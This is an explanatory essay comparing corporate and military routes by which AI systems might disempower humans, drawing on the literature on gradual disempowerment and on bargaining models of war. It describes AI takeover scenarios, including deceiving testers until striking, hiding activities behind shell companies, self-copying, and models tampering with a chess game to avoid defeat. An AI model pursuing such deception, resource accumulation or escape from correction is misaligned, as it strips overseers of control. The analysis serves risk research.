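# Corporate Influence or Military Conflict: Two Routes by Which AI Could Gain Power over Humans

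## The two routes and what counts as losing power

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed many ways AI systems could gain power over humans, and most follow one of two routes. In one, an AI starts out handling purchasing for a shipping firm, does the job well, and is given more to run. Twenty years later, it or a crowd of similar systems decides whom several thousand companies hire, which farmland they buy and which legislators' campaigns they fund. All of this is legal. In the other, an AI fights a war against humans with drones, cyberattacks or engineered diseases, and wins.

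On the *corporate route*, AI gains power through companies by earning, owning, hiring, contracting, lobbying and funding politics, mostly within the law. On the *military route*, humans lose power through large-scale violence. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, places both routes under a single premise of the usual argument for catastrophe. Superhuman AI with bad goals would satisfy that premise either by destroying humanity rapidly or by gradually coming to control the future as it accumulates power and resources.

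People preparing for the two routes need to watch for different signs and use different safeguards. Signs of the corporate route would include rising unsupervised spending by AI systems and a growing share of major corporate decisions made by AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking both. Signs of the military route would include an AI that can hide its plans from testers or copy itself to new servers. Safeguards against one route don't transfer well to the other. For example, a cap on political donations does nothing to stop an engineered pathogen.

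### Power, and what it takes to lose it

The usual definition of power in this literature comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where power is roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. This includes money, computing hardware, land, weapons and access to a senator. The definition is deliberately neutral about method. Carlsmith's list of ways an AI might seek power includes lobbying and regulatory capture (getting a regulator to serve the industry it is meant to regulate) as well as hacking and biological weapons. Carlsmith adds that an AI's main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want. So predicting that an AI will seek power does not settle which of the two routes it would take.

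A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers, or humans in general, want. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI being hostile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent went to the old spot instead of the coin, because it had learned the wrong goal.

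Most of the worry is about *disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered humans as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that humanity loses both its influence over where civilization goes and any realistic means of regaining it. Together, these descriptions define disempowerment as humans as a whole irreversibly losing the ability to command resources and steer outcomes.

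The words "as a whole" rule out ordinary tyranny, in which some humans lose power to other humans, but they do not require a single AI ruler. Carlsmith makes a comparison with chimpanzees, which have lost out to humans collectively even though no one human or human institution runs the world.

The condition about reversal rules out much everyday delegation. A board that lets an AI set prices, but could take those decisions back within a week, has given up very little power. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone isn't enough to cause permanent disempowerment, because humans may keep decision rights, the option to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who argues that delegation would lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain how these safeguards would stop working.

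People can also lose power under this definition without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks toward zero, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and land because AI systems outbid them. People experiencing relative disempowerment might see strong GDP growth, good medicine and low crime, and have no particular reason to think anything had gone wrong.

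### Takeover without disempowerment, and the reverse

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. Writers often use "AI takeover" and "human disempowerment" interchangeably, but on this definition every takeover involves disempowerment, while disempowerment can happen without a takeover. For example, a group of people might use AI to seize power from everyone else. Or AI might spread into so many parts of life that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand and steer, even though no AI has seized power.

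The distinction between AI gaining power and humans losing it matters more for comparing the two routes. Bales thinks that treating power like territory, where any gain for AI must be a loss for humans, confuses two meanings of "power".

One is *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Illegitimate power-over is what Bales calls domination, and it always has a victim: if someone dominates, someone else suffers domination. (Legitimate power-over need not hurt anyone. A good basketball coach has plenty of it.)

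The other kind is *power-to*, the capacity to get a wide range of things done, which one party can gain without anyone else losing power. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and gains power-to, and the patients gain some too because they survive. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal concerns power-to, so concluding that humans will be disempowered requires a further step.

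Bales suggests that an AI might want power over humans, either to use their labor or to stop them from interfering, or that it might gather resources humans need without caring about humans at all. How bad things get then depends heavily on the scope of the AI's goals. A stock-trading system built to advise on one particular trade within the next minute has little use for controlling civilization, whereas one built to make as much money as possible forever has a reason to treat even slight human interference as a cost and can always use more resources. Narrow goals don't entirely remove the problem, because a very large number of modest systems could together strip the world of resources. Bales mentions that possibility but leaves the analysis for another paper.

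Whether humans lose power also depends on the AI's methods. An AI that gets human labor by paying good wages may leave its workers with good lives, and Bales notes that nations often prefer trade to war for selfish reasons, since war harms even the winner. An AI could still control people through economic leverage. But the argument that AI would disempower humans is most direct if force works better than trade. If trade works better, the argument also needs an explanation of how buying and hiring would end with humans losing control.

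Besides domination, Bales describes two other ways humans might lose power. One is *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer get food and shelter or build decent lives. The other is *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity no longer has a say in the direction of civilization. These losses can occur separately. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep the Earth and flourish on it, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilization in which humans have no voice. Bales leaves partly open whether this counts as disempowerment, because the answer depends on how bad we think the arrangement is. A lost war could plausibly bring all three losses at once. AI systems that gained wealth lawfully would most obviously threaten disenfranchisement, and it is much less clear whether they would also bring the other two.

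Dung sees a narrower gap. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung reasons that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so misaligned AI will try to do it, and will succeed if it is capable of doing so by 2100. Much of the disagreement is about how large that range is. If most misaligned AIs have open-ended goals, Dung's inference looks good. Bales agrees that the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if we assume that AI systems will be far more capable than humans and will pursue such goals without limit, but considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

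### What the corporate route could mean

Companies matter here because a company is a *legal person*, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI without that status needs a company or a cooperative human to hold its money. But people who say that AI will gain power "like a corporation" can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the *owners* of AI companies will gain power. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which the people who control AI hold so much power that almost everyone else loses any meaningful say over their own lives. That would be terrible, and to those who lost power it might not feel very different from rule by machines. But some humans would still be in charge, with AI as their tool, so this is neither AI gaining power nor disempowerment as defined above.

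Or they may mean that AI systems will gain power by working through companies that humans still own. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms this way. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers, a company that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that doesn't. The shareholders still own everything on paper. AI systems can also gain power this way secretly. Carlsmith mentions an AI hiding its activities behind a shell company or paying humans to do things for it. The owner is an obvious check on all this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes companies called "A-corps" as legal shells for AI agents, observes that a human owner won't naturally let the company's assets serve the AI's private goals. That seems right, as long as the owner can tell what the AI is doing with the assets.

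The most radical version is that companies run by AI will *escape anyone's direction*. They may have no human owner with real control, and Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems could effectively own themselves. The analogy with existing corporations is weakest here. Carlsmith points out that today's corporations, however powerful, depend on human abilities and values because humans staff them. Employees can refuse, leak or quit. A company without any humans in it lacks that check, so we may learn less about it from our long experience with corporations.

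### What the military route could mean

The phrase "war with AI" is just as loose. In an *open war* between AI systems and humans, both sides know that they are in a conflict and either could offer terms. This case best fits the bargaining model of war, in which fighting wastes resources and rational opponents fight only when something stops them from agreeing on a split. Carlsmith lists some advantages an AI side might have: no "return address" to retaliate against, immunity to biological weapons, and backup copies. Humans would have the advantage that the world's infrastructure suits them. They would probably also have AI systems of their own, which Bales expects to narrow the gap.

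A *surprise attack* gives humans no chance to bargain, because they learn about the conflict only when it starts. A misaligned AI behaves well through testing, and maybe for years afterward, because an early move would get it caught. It strikes once it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to defeat all its opponents combined. Kulveit and colleagues write that most discussion of AI risk has focused on either this kind of abrupt move after a period of deception or deliberate misuse by humans.

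AI could also gain power through *war between states*, without attacking anyone on its own initiative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries relying on humans for defense may fall behind countries willing to give AI more authority, so rivals push each other to hand over more and more. They also note that soldiers and police can refuse orders, which has always limited what governments can do, and that automation removes this limit. An AI might follow every order throughout such a war, and humans might still find afterward that they could not take back control.

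The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and *passive* loss of control, in which society comes to rely so heavily on AI that human control wears away. These categories correspond only roughly to the military and corporate routes, respectively. For example, an AI that hides from its makers behind a shell company is actively undermining control without violence, while a government that automates its army because a rival has done so is passively losing control during an arms race.

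One route can also lead to the other. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, points out that Hitler and Putin both first gained power through democratic processes and then gradually removed the checks on it, and it sees nothing to stop AI from doing the same. An AI could earn a fortune legally and spend it on weapons. That case probably shouldn't count as evidence for one route alone, because it depends on both.

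### A lopsided comparison

The corporate route is defined as AI gaining power, and the military route as humans losing it. These are different outcomes, so asking which route is "more likely" can easily end up comparing a weak claim with a strong one.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI systems lawfully come to control a large part of the economy, and a 5% chance that humans permanently lose control if that happens. The probability of disempowerment by the corporate route is then 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that AI wins a war against humanity, and that a human defeat would be permanent. The military route is then more likely to disempower humans, even though the corporate route is almost seventeen times more likely to give AI great power. If the 5% were 20% instead, the probability of disempowerment by the corporate route would be 10%,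 well above the military route's 3%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely humans are to lose control permanently once AI controls much of the economy, and evidence that companies are handing more decisions to AI isn't enough to determine that.

People disagree sharply about what the number should be. Those who believe in *gradual disempowerment* would put it high. They think the loss builds up as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any coordinated seizure of power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI is aligned, handing decisions to it could be a very good outcome and could even increase humans' effective control of their situation. On that view, a large transfer of decisions to AI may not be a loss.

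*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, sets out the standard argument with separate premises that AI systems would seek power over humans, that this would grow into full disempowerment, and that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Each premise can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith, who is worried about these risks, still allows that sharing power with AI may turn out to be the right path for humanity, provided that humans choose it knowingly and without being forced.

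On the military route, too, a high chance of war does not mean a high chance that humans lose. If humans win, AI ends up with less power than it had before, and a war that wrecks the power grids and chip factories could leave both sides worse off.

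## The case that AI gains power through companies

The strongest case for the corporate route requires companies that want to make money and AI that does most paid work better than people do, but the AI doesn't have to want power. Firms that delegate more to AI outcompete firms that delegate less, so AI comes to make more of the economy's decisions about spending, hiring and suppliers. Workers no longer receive most of the income. The firms that now receive it spend some of it on influencing laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws favor still more delegation. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of this loop.

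### From delegation to political influence

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the competitive pressure with two investment firms that use equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team work out why the AI recommends each trade before anyone acts on it, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes much more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

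Delegation can spread this way even if no manager changes their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that two groups of firms start out the same size, and that the group with light oversight grows 10% a year while the careful group grows 5%. The group with light oversight would produce about 72% of their combined output after 20 years and about 91% after 50.

This argument holds only if overseeing AI costs companies more than it saves them. A trading firm that checks nothing can lose everything in an afternoon, and a hospital that lets AI make bad decisions will pay damages in court. The argument therefore concerns a time when AI makes so few mistakes that checking its work is mostly a waste of money. Even before then, AI labor has some advantages that don't depend on its judgment. A firm can copy a good AI worker for the price of the computing power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human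 labor comes with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI labor has few equivalent costs.

People will probably face competition from human-AI teams before they face it from AI alone, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants. If the teams' work is cheaper or better than purely human work, it will outcompete that work even if it reflects human values less well. Important work could then gradually move away from what people care about while a person still approves all of it.

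How much power AI gains through companies depends heavily on which jobs it takes over. An AI that chooses a company's suppliers, unlike one that drives a forklift, influences which other firms survive. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate internally to work faster, and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster. Eventually the companies form a closed "production web" that needs neither human workers nor human customers, and they have no business reason to protect people.

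In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to show that the economy consists mainly of people making things for other people. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers earn that money by working. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while as automation proceeds, then collapse before it is complete, so a few years of rising pay would be weak evidence that wages will hold up.

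The 60% figure measures who gets paid, however, which is different from who makes decisions, and much of the remaining 40% already goes to people who own capital. If labor's share fell to zero, the immediate effect would be to make some shareholders enormously rich. That could be terrible for everyone else, but humans would still control the money. Humans would be disempowered only if the owners also lost control over what their companies do with it.

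Finally, companies could use their money to gain political influence. The tobacco industry spent decades trying to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking, and companies that build AI already have a financial reason to oppose some AI regulation. The argument requires only that money buys some influence and that the firms with the most to gain from delegating to AI become much richer than they are now, not that corporate political influence has grown over the past century. Those firms might then lobby against rules that make further delegation more expensive, such as a requirement that a human approve large purchases.

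### Why human control may depend on human work

Beneath the loop is a more general theory about why societies serve the people in them. Kulveit and colleagues set it out in six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line *explicitly*, by voting or choosing what to buy, and *implicitly*, because the systems can't run without human labor and thought.
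3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, humans will probably end up disempowered, perhaps so badly that they can't feed themselves.

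Implicit control is easy to overlook because we have never lived without it. A chemical company that plans to dump toxic waste in a river needs chemists, truck drivers and accountants to go along. Some will refuse, others will demand more money, and one may call a reporter. Their resistance makes harmful projects slower and more expensive, even though nobody designed it as a safeguard. A company with a competent AI workforce could avoid this resistance. People would also lose some explicit control, because workers can't use a strike to pressure an employer who doesn't need them.

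The third claim deserves the most scrutiny. Retired people do very little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, and one obvious reason is that they vote. This suggests that explicit control can survive without much economic leverage. But retired people live among workers, many of whom are their children or expect to retire themselves. No government has had an electorate in which almost everyone was economically unnecessary, so we can't tell from this example whether votes alone would be enough.

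The theory also doesn't require any particular AI to be misaligned. Every system could do what its employer asks while the economy as a whole moves toward outcomes no one would have chosen. If people stay rich (relative disempowerment), most of the growth might go into computing infrastructure that serves AI operations. If they don't (absolute disempowerment), markets might stop supplying goods for people that take a lot of resources to make. People might then be unable to afford heating, even while cheap AI labor makes other things, such as personalized films, abundant.

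### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments can be relied on to intervene, because governments, like companies, have served people partly out of need. States have relied on their citizens for taxes, labor and military service, and this helped push states toward public schooling and wider political rights. The paper gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that needed educated populations and became democracies about two generations later.

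AI could weaken each of these ties. If most tax revenue comes from AI profits, a government has less reason to invest in its people. AI police wouldn't refuse orders, and could help rulers predict and stop a protest before it starts. AI officials would also appeal to rulers because they don't build power bases or take bribes. Elections could continue, and politicians would still vote on laws, but they might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as formal authority persisting after effective influence has disappeared.

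The best existing evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live off income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the facts fit the theory better. Many Saudis live comfortably but have almost no say in who governs them, which looks a lot like relative disempowerment. But Norway, which also earns a great deal from oil, was already a democracy when it found the oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. A country with strong institutions may therefore be able to keep them when its government comes to depend less on taxes.

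Using one system to fix another can also create new problems. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people can pay the rent, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that the state gains leverage over them just as they lose their leverage over it. If the government regulates AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more power over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help with that, but would leave policy more exposed to whatever is shaping public opinion.

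AI could be shaping much of human culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this limit would weaken if AI systems could keep spreading an ideology without human believers.

These drawbacks are real, but they don't show that the remedies would fail. A government that taxes AI profits now, while it still needs its citizens, could write their share of those profits into law before their bargaining position gets worse. *Position* recommends passing the tax early for this reason.

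### Companies without humans

AI could gain influence inside companies that people still own, but the historian Yuval Noah Harari worries about companies with no people in them. UK Human Rights Blog's *No more human rights?* (2016) gives an early version of the idea. The law already treats Toyota as a legal person although the company has no body or mind, so it might one day treat an algorithm the same way. The algorithm could then own a venture capital fund without obeying any human.

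Harari returned to the idea in a January 2026 speech at Davos, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). New Zealand has recognized rivers as legal persons and India has recognized certain gods, but he argued that such personhood has always been a kind of fiction because human trustees make the decisions, as executives do for corporations. AI would be different because it could soon decide for itself when to buy a company or file a lawsuit. Harari also pointed out that a country that refuses to recognize AI persons would still have to decide whether to admit AI-run corporations from a country that does.

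In June 2026, Harari responded in the Financial Times to a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, for a legal category for non-human companies. The Italian version of the column, *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (Harari, 2026), lists purchases, sales, hiring, investments, lawsuits and political donations as decisions AI could make in such a company. Such a company could fund candidates who promise more rights to AI-run companies, then use those rights to earn more money for the next election. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes Harari describing corporations "lobbying politicians, suing you in court, and there is no human behind."

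In the version of his column that appears in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, Harari argues that it would be dangerous to have no human behind a company, because human executives have lives outside it. They want the company to succeed, but they also want to stay out of jail. An AI executive has no such competing interest, and if its existence depended on the company, it might do almost anything to avoid bankruptcy. Harari cites an experiment in which advanced AI models that were losing to a strong chess program tampered with the game to avoid defeat, and asks what would happen if the game were a country's economy. The experiment shows that a system can pursue the goal it was given by breaking rules its makers took for granted, though it can't tell us much about how an AI would run a mining company.

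Harari's historical example is the Dutch East India Company, which burned down Jayakarta, built Batavia on the site and governed an empire from there for the benefit of its shareholders. Humans ran the company, yet it slaughtered the population of the Banda Islands for resisting its demand that they trade with no one else, as The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) recounts. Any restraint its officers felt did not prevent the massacre, so the example is good evidence that a company can rule a territory brutally but weaker evidence that human executives prevent this.

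Brakel adds that a corporation acts at the speed of the people who direct it, while someone could copy an AI overnight into thousands or millions of near-identical versions with much the same interests. In a reply published by Argentina's Presidencia de la Nación, Milei argues that companies have to compete with one another, whereas only governments hold a monopoly of power. Competition does limit what any one company can do. But in the argument from Kulveit and colleagues, competition also makes firms hand over decisions to AI, so it can't be the whole answer.

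Harari proposes denying AI legal personhood. That would block one version of the corporate route, but not the one in which humans own the companies on paper while AI runs them.

### Handing over control

MIRI predicts that humans will give AI this kind of position "willingly and enthusiastically" because AI makes things work better. In 2016, for example, Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed for cooling its servers by 40%. Once a saving like that is available, people come to expect it, and they build the next system on the assumption that the AI will be there.

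According to the essay, early safety researchers debated how tightly developers would contain powerful AI. They thought developers might not cut it off from all networks, but assumed nobody would simply connect it to the internet. Developers did, and also let it write and run code, because customers found this useful. This is decent evidence of what companies will do when caution costs money and the danger seems remote, but weaker evidence of what they would do after a serious accident.

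MIRI also argues that the AI most able to threaten humanity would be the most capable one, and people connect the most capable AI to everything it can improve. So by the time a system is dangerous, it will probably already be running much of the economy. MIRI expects that a superintelligence with bad goals could then use the resources it manages to build its own power supplies and supply chains, beyond human supervision. The essay supports the corporate route to power, but leaves open whether AI would eventually take over by force.

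A related argument from online discussions of AI risk is that corporate dominance and AI takeover at some point become the same thing. In this scenario, a corporation uses AI to make more money. The AI finds that pursuing some additional goals makes the corporation more successful, so the corporation delegates more to it, until it makes no practical difference whether the corporation or the AI is in charge. The AI directs resources without needing public office or shows of submission from humans, and people may understand how they lost control only in hindsight.

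If shareholders can still fire the AI, corporate dominance is a problem of some people having too much power over others, but if they can't, it is a new kind of problem. There is probably no clear boundary between the two cases, though they can end very differently even when they are hard to tell apart halfway through.

In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organization Forethought, described how a few organizations could gain this kind of dominance without fighting. Hadshar suggests thinking of AI systems as workers. In this scenario, some companies and governments suddenly have the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of efficient employees who work around the clock, while everyone else stays the same size. Hadshar imagines these organizations mainly turning the public against their opponents and offering other powerful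 groups things they want in exchange for being left alone, rather than building robot armies.

In Hadshar's scenario, the United States still holds elections. Parties use AI to help choose their candidates, and the big technology companies that run the AI have biased it toward people who approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best government handouts. Voters are getting richer and are happy to go along with this. A small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment, and influences public opinion on questions such as whether AI deserves rights.

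This is possible because AI makes it much easier to turn money into labor. A billionaire today can't simply hire a million more competent workers, because people have particular skills and refuse some jobs, and very large organizations are hard to run. With AI, the billionaire can buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI, as long as chips are available. Wealth then produces power more quickly, and that power can produce more wealth.

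Hadshar's scenario leaves a small human elite in charge, served by an AI workforce that is intensely loyal to it. For AI to gain power instead, the elite would also have to lose control of that workforce. If the AI systems only appeared loyal, the same handouts and deals would have put AI in charge, and the voters might not notice any difference.

### Why this route might be easier than war

The simplest reason to think that the corporate route is easier is that existing institutions protect whoever holds property and contracts. The courts and the police would help an AI keep a port it had bought, but it would have to fight them to keep one it had seized.

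An AI that works through companies can also pay people to cooperate, whereas a war would give them a reason to work against it. Humans are versatile workers who can already build power plants and drive trucks, so hiring them may be the cheapest way for an AI to get physical work done. The people it hires have families to support and little reason to ask who ultimately benefits.

AI could also gain power through companies without any single event that alarms people. After a drone attack, everyone knows that something has gone wrong. The closest corporate equivalent may be a quarterly report showing that AI approved 60% of a company's purchases, up from 55%. People would see that growth as good, and each step would look much like the previous one.

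AI systems could gain power through companies without conspiring. A rebellion requires one very powerful AI, or many AIs that coordinate undetected. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires only separate systems doing separate jobs for firms and governments that each respond to their own incentives. Testing each AI for hidden plans wouldn't reveal the problem, because there might be no plan to find.

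The corporate route may be easiest to start when nobody is steering it, but that version may also be the easiest to stop, because nobody is defending it against correction. A law that required human approval for large investments would face opposition from companies that stood to lose money, but no hidden strategist would be looking for ways around it. Hadshar tends to agree that deliberate efforts by powerful actors are more worrying than impersonal forces, though with some doubt about how clear the distinction is, and expects that we will probably face the deliberate kind.

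### Would people notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice AI gaining power and still fail to stop it, because their means of resistance would be weakening at the same time. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from AI would be using their growing wealth to influence it. The more a rule limiting AI costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. And if only some countries adopt such a rule, the others may grow faster, until the most powerful economies are the ones where people have the least control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI influence to delay the problem rather than solve it.

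People may also lose the ability to take the work back. Students have less reason to train for a job they expect AI to take, and firms have less reason to teach it, so human skills can decline even before the AI arrives. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper about replacing workers with AI, describes organizations that record the savings immediately and discover later that nobody knows how to maintain the systems they depend on. A board might keep the legal right to replace its AI with people but find nobody suitable to hire.

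MIRI considers the most drastic response, shutting the AI down. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and Americans were instead asked to dim their lights voluntarily for one minute. Shutting down AI would do much more harm to a society that relies on it. If AI lets a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, going back to the old way means letting 100 more people die every week, even though the old way seemed acceptable at the time.

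The Edison story shows that people won't accept much disruption for a tribute, but they accepted a lot more in the spring of 2020, when governments closed schools, borders and much of the economy within a few weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19. Hospitals were visibly filling up then, though, and the corporate route might never produce anything that frightening. But it would leave years for smaller measures that don't require switching off the power, such as a ban on political donations by AI-run companies. Hadshar also thinks that AI tools could help ordinary people coordinate, which might make the majority more powerful than it has ever been.

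*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, and another critic has tried to say exactly what would have to go wrong. This critic lists three conditions that will probably hold and that would make complete disempowerment much less likely:

- AI developers can prevent flagrant lying and tampering with measurements by their AI systems.
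- No powerful society gives highly productive AI strong rights, especially property rights, before it is confident that AI shares human values. Some companies may have no human staff, but humans still own the surplus they produce.
- There is no global war that seems worth fighting despite a real chance that it would destroy humanity.

The critic is least sure about the first condition, and puts the chance that AI able to replace humans would scheme at perhaps 20%. If all three conditions hold, owners and politicians can find out what their AI is doing and replace it. Shareholders would then probably get extremely rich, but that falls short of disempowerment. The critic asks for a plausible story in which shareholders also lose their purchasing power and no politician wins an election by pointing out that people are starving while the economy builds things nobody wants.

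One co-author of the paper has replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the conditions fully broke down. Preventing outright lies isn't enough, because much harm comes from ruthless optimization and from misleading people with true statements. Disempowerment doesn't require a war either. AI may not get legal rights, but it could get much the same thing in practice, because competition rewards firms that let AI make decisions, and those decisions are hard to oversee. Many investors already have little idea what the companies they own are doing. A chief executive who discovers a harmful practice can end it at one company, but that does little good if every competitor continues it. The co-author expects the condition about AI rights to be the most important and the first to fail.

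The critic responds that ignorant investors do fine. People who couldn't name half the companies in their pension fund still receive the returns, and there is no huge gap between what shareholders want and what companies do. This seems to matter a lot for absolute disempowerment, since it is hard to see how people who collect most of the profits from a booming economy would be unable to buy food. It matters less for relative disempowerment, because investors can receive dividends and still have no idea how to change what the companies are building.

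Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy as a precedent for owners losing power. The aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs could overtake the landowners because they kept their profits and chose what to do with them. AI systems could overtake shareholders in the same way only if they came to control what they earned, whether or not they legally owned it.

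## The case that AI and humanity go to war

War destroys factories and other things the winner would have liked to own, and both sides know this before they start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is why two sides that can guess roughly how it would end don't agree on that outcome in advance instead of fighting.

The goals of an AI and a human government might conflict sharply, but so do those of a house buyer and a seller, who usually agree on a price. Anyone who predicts a war between AI and humanity has to explain what would stop the two sides from making a deal.

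### What each side would accept

The *bargaining model of war* makes the puzzle precise. Suppose two sides, A and B, both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins the pot with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, but the war destroys a share d of it.

A gets p(1 − d) on average from fighting, so A will accept any peaceful share of at least that much. B gets (1 − p)(1 − d) on average, so B will accept any deal that leaves A with at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which simplifies to p(1 − d) + d. The most B will let A have is therefore larger than the least A will accept by d, the share that the war would have destroyed.

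For example, suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Each side can then expect to get 40% from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 40% and 60%.

A stronger side gets a better deal in this model, but it still has no reason to fight. If A's chance of winning is 90%, the range rises to 0.72–0.92. So a very powerful AI might get most of the pot without fighting, because humans would know what they'd get if they refused.

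The model assumes that the sides agree on the odds, can trust each other to keep a deal, can divide the pot, and don't enjoy gambling. Fearon thinks failures of the first two assumptions explain most of the wars that rational leaders fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows why the other two matter less. If A and B both want a throne that they can't divide, they could draw lots for it, with the same odds that each would have in a war. Even a side that loves gambling would prefer this to war, because nobody would have to die. But the loser could refuse to hand over the throne, so the obstacle is again that the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal.

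In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. He argues that such systems and humans would be unusually bad at reaching a deal because they would disagree about who would win, AI would be getting stronger, and the two sides would have few natural ways to keep a war limited.

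### Disagreement about who would win

Two sides can't make a deal if they are both too optimistic about winning a war. Let pA be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, pB be B's estimate of A's chance, and d be the share of the total at stake that war would destroy. A demands at least pA(1 − d), while B will let A have at most pB(1 − d) + d. No split satisfies them both if (pA − pB)(1 − d) is greater than d.

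Suppose an AI thinks it has a 70% chance of beating humans, humans think the AI has a 30% chance, and war would destroy 20% of the pot. The AI expects to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot by fighting, so it demands at least that much. Humans also expect to get 0.56 by fighting, so they offer the AI at most 0.44, and there is no deal. The formula gives the same result, because the 0.4 gap between the two estimates times the 0.8 of the pot that survives is 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 that war destroys.

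The disagreement has to be fairly large, though. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot (d = 0.2), the two estimates must differ by more than 25 percentage points to rule out a deal. If war would destroy half the pot, no disagreement is large enough, even if each side is certain that it would win.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of winning such a war would be hard to estimate. Developers measure AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and wars between humans are a limited guide because nerve gas doesn't damage data centers and an AI might make decisions far faster than any general. AI systems also tend to behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they trained on.

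But if neither side has any idea who would win a war, both might put their chances at 50% and divide what is at stake evenly. Goldstein recognizes this and gives reasons to expect their estimates to differ. AIs and humans may analyze the same evidence in different ways, and either side may bluff. Many people may also go on thinking of AI as a docile tool, so they would put humanity's chance of winning close to 100% and see no need to bargain.

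The last of these seems the most plausible, but it relies on people being irrational by Fearon's strict definition. Two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so rational sides can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It could have tried to get better terms by sharing what it knew, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat Japan.

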